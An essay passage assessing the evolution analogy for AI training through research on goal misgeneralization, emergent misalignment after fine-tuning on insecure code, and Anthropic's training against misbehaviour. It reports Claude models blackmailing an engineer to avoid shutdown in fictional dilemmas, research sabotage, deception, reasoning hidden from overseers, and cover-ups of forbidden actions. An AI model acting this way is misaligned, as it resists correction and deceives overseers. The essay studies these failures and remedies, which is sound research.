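Neither research group claims to have found a network that searches for plans and judges them by an internal standard, which is what Hubinger and colleagues originally worried about. Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour alone, so an agent can have a goal in their sense without representing or wanting anything. The game-playing agents also had no language, so no one could have told them about the coin.

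Instructions do not always determine which goal a model pursues. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples in which the model asked for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression. They also instructed it to answer once it knew every value. Given "6 + 2", Gopher often asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering. This learning happened in the prompt, without any change to the weights, and Gopher is far weaker than current models.

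### Narrow training that changes a model's character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow fine-tuning emergent misalignment.

Others have since reproduced the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that GPT-4o got worse on all six tests after training on insecure code. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares the original versions of four models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and versions fine-tuned on secure code. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and alignment fell after the insecure training in all four models.

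The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found no effect in one model with 32 billion weights. The paper also compares models from four families, and those that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60. Part of that correlation may arise because a better-aligned model has more room to get worse.

Models trained on insecure code can become deceptive in conversation, which is hard to explain by analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave humans many separate drives, and people who reason from it usually expect an AI to acquire a similar collection of specific, odd preferences. They would expect training on insecure code to produce a habit of writing insecure code and perhaps a few related quirks. Animal breeding can have broader effects, as when pigs bred for leanness also became fearful, but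 such examples give little reason to predict that training on bad code would lead to deception.

Pretraining offers a better explanation, because a model that has learned to predict human text can represent many kinds of character, and fine-tuning may strengthen whichever one best fits the new examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to features inside the model that correspond to such characters.

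A toy calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that a model behaves like an honest character 95 percent of the time and a malicious one 5 percent of the time. The honest character would write a given piece of insecure code with probability 0.01, and the malicious one with probability 0.5. If training multiplies each character's share by the probability it gives to the example and then rescales the shares to add up to 1, the malicious share becomes

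0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.72

A second example raises it to 99 percent. Real fine-tuning takes far more examples, but it follows the same rule as the replicator equation, with probability in place of fitness. The mathematics of selection therefore helps to explain emergent misalignment. The history of human evolution does not, because the human genome doesn't contain a set of complete adult characters for selection to choose from.

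If the honest character is still present, it should be easy to bring back. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when those answers came from a different field than the original bad answers. The researchers caution that this finding applies only to this kind of misalignment. They also found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless text written by people. That result fits the explanation less well, because nothing in the text should have favoured a malicious character.

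Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training damages alignment broadly but unevenly across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the training helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted that activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions, as one would expect if both depend on shared weights. They tried different learning schedules in search of a solution that fitted the training data equally well without the broad harm, but found no strong example. Developers can learn more from such measurements than from comparisons with human ancestors.

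### When good conduct carries over

If bad conduct learned from narrow training can spread to other situations, good conduct might too. Anthropic tested this after finding that its Claude models, like those of other companies, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes of the misbehaviour. Training for good conduct might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or the training for good conduct might have had gaps. They think gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to use software tools. In these unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining,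 much of it probably from science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The analogy with evolution is consistent with this explanation but did not predict it. In the inner-goal argument, training strengthens a proxy that later leads to harm, whereas here the problem came mainly from behaviour that training for good conduct had not affected.

The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured its average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

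| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of correct behaviour in dilemmas very similar to the tests had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also included ethical reasoning had a large effect on those tests, but training on similar dilemmas did not improve results on separate audits of the model's conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. Kutasov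 and colleagues warn that such training can remove the signs of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

The advice examples look much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only responds. They still matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and produced the best overall score on a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

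In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The toy calculation suggests why bare refusals did so little. A model that objects to blackmail on principle and a model that has only learned to refuse in scenes of this kind would both give the refusals in the training data. If they are equally likely to give them, even 10,000 examples leave their shares unchanged. Adding reasons to the refusals can separate the two, because a model following the narrow rule is less likely to produce a careful argument about privacy or honesty. This account is a conjecture. The reasons were also explanations in the model's answers, not its private reasoning, and a model could learn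 to write good explanations without being guided by them.

Natural selection cannot teach reasons. For example, it can favour an animal that shares food, but it cannot teach the animal why sharing is good. The success of the advice examples therefore counts against the prediction that training for good conduct stays narrow, though the failure of the bare refusals supports that prediction.

Other recent evidence is also mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.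 Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Alignment training often generalizes poorly, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which comes from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

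These accounts can both be right. Chen and colleagues measured whether correcting one fault carries over to new tests of the same fault, which is easier to achieve than giving a model a consistent character. Together, the findings suggest that good conduct stays limited to the situations covered in training often enough to be a serious problem, but that the choice of training data can change this. Reasoning from evolution suggests the problem but not which data would help.

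### Whether the analogy predicts anything besides failure

Critics of the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent question whether it has predicted anything about training other than catastrophe. It does not help anyone choose between the optimizer Adam and its variant AdamW, or explain which patterns networks learn easily. They argue that if it fails on these everyday questions, nobody should rely on it for the most important one, whether training will lead to catastrophe.

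One defender answered with a list of other parallels, including these:

| In evolution | In training |
|---|---|
| A species adapts closely to one niche and does badly outside it | A model fits its training data closely and does badly on new data |
| A species loses structures it no longer needs | A model that learns a second task often loses abilities from the first |
| Mutation rates work best in a middle range | Step sizes work best in a middle range |
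| Some chemical can poison almost any organism | Some misleading input can fool almost any network |
| Resistant bacteria lose to ordinary ones when no antibiotic is present | Networks trained to resist misleading inputs usually do worse overall |

The defender was less certain of some other parallels. One likens evolution's long quiet periods and bursts of change to grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to handle new examples long after it has memorized its training data.

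The critics reply that such matches are easy to find once the facts are known. They also point out that engineers usually reduce the step size as training goes on, and see no equivalent in evolution. The defender suggests that the equivalent is the lower mutation rate per letter of DNA that complex organisms tend to have. From this, someone might have guessed that a network should take smaller steps as it becomes more complex, but nobody seems to have made that guess in advance. The critics also say that grokking is not typical of training and has a different cause from bursts of evolution, which come from changes in the environment.

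Critics of the evolution analogy prefer to compare networks with brains, which have inspired several successful designs. In experience replay, for example, an agent learns again from stored memories, much as the hippocampus seems to replay recent events. The critics know of no similar contribution from evolution. Evolution strategies are a counterexample, although most developers still use gradients. But a comparison can inspire new designs without helping to predict how existing ones will behave.

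The list is a fair reply to the objection that the analogy predicts only doom. However, most of the items on it would hold for almost any process that improves a complicated system by small steps under limited conditions. None of the items concerns which goal a learner ends up with, so the list adds little support to the strong form of the inner-goal argument.

The critics' best point is that what counts as simple differs between evolution and gradient descent. A small mutation can set off years of growth and learning while barely lengthening the genome. A network has to compute each token in a limited number of layers, so training favours solutions that need few successive steps. A proxy that was easy for evolution to find may therefore be hard for gradient descent to find, and vice versa. This doesn't refute the general claim that searches find easy proxies first, but that claim gives no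 reason to expect gradient descent to find the same proxies as evolution.

### Direct evidence and systems not yet built

Some critics go further and argue that direct evidence has made the analogy with evolution redundant. Twenty years ago, human evolution may have been among the best available guides to how a trained mind would turn out. Researchers can now study the question directly by training a model, changing one thing and training it again. Similarly, an insurer who knows nothing about a driver has to rely on the average for all drivers, but hardly needs it after seeing the driver's record for ten years.

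For current models, the critics are largely right. Where evolution and the experiments agree, as in CoinRun, the experiments also show how often the problem occurs, what causes it and how to remedy it. Evolution would have been a poor guide to emergent misalignment. The inner-goal argument doesn't need evolution as a premise, since it can start from the fact that we can't tell from a low loss how a network achieves it. Human evolution is then one example among many, and no longer the most informative.

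Defenders reply that the argument was always about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on learned optimization, for example, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could really succeed in acting against human control. Evidence from current models may not extend to such situations, because developers cannot safely collect failures in them. Developers have to extrapolate from safe situations or stage fictional dangers, which a capable model may recognize as fictional. Humans, by contrast, actually acquired powerful new options, such as contraception.

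The problem grows with the scale of use. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, or 3,000 cases per million uses. That limit holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on their dilemmas does not guarantee that it is safe in every situation.

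Direct evidence may also become harder to interpret. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers who read that reasoning may miss more. Claude and other AI models have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents are direct evidence of misconduct, but investigators still have to work out what the model was pursuing.

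The defenders are right that there is a gap in the evidence, but evolution can fill only a little of it, because ancestral humans never had fitness as a goal to keep or lose. Smaller or earlier models are usually more similar to the systems in question. The corrections that Chen and colleagues tested carried over to models 4.7 times larger, which is useful evidence about the next model of a similar kind but much weaker evidence about an AI that could defeat its overseers. Human evolution is still some evidence about such an AI, because nobody has observed a closer case.
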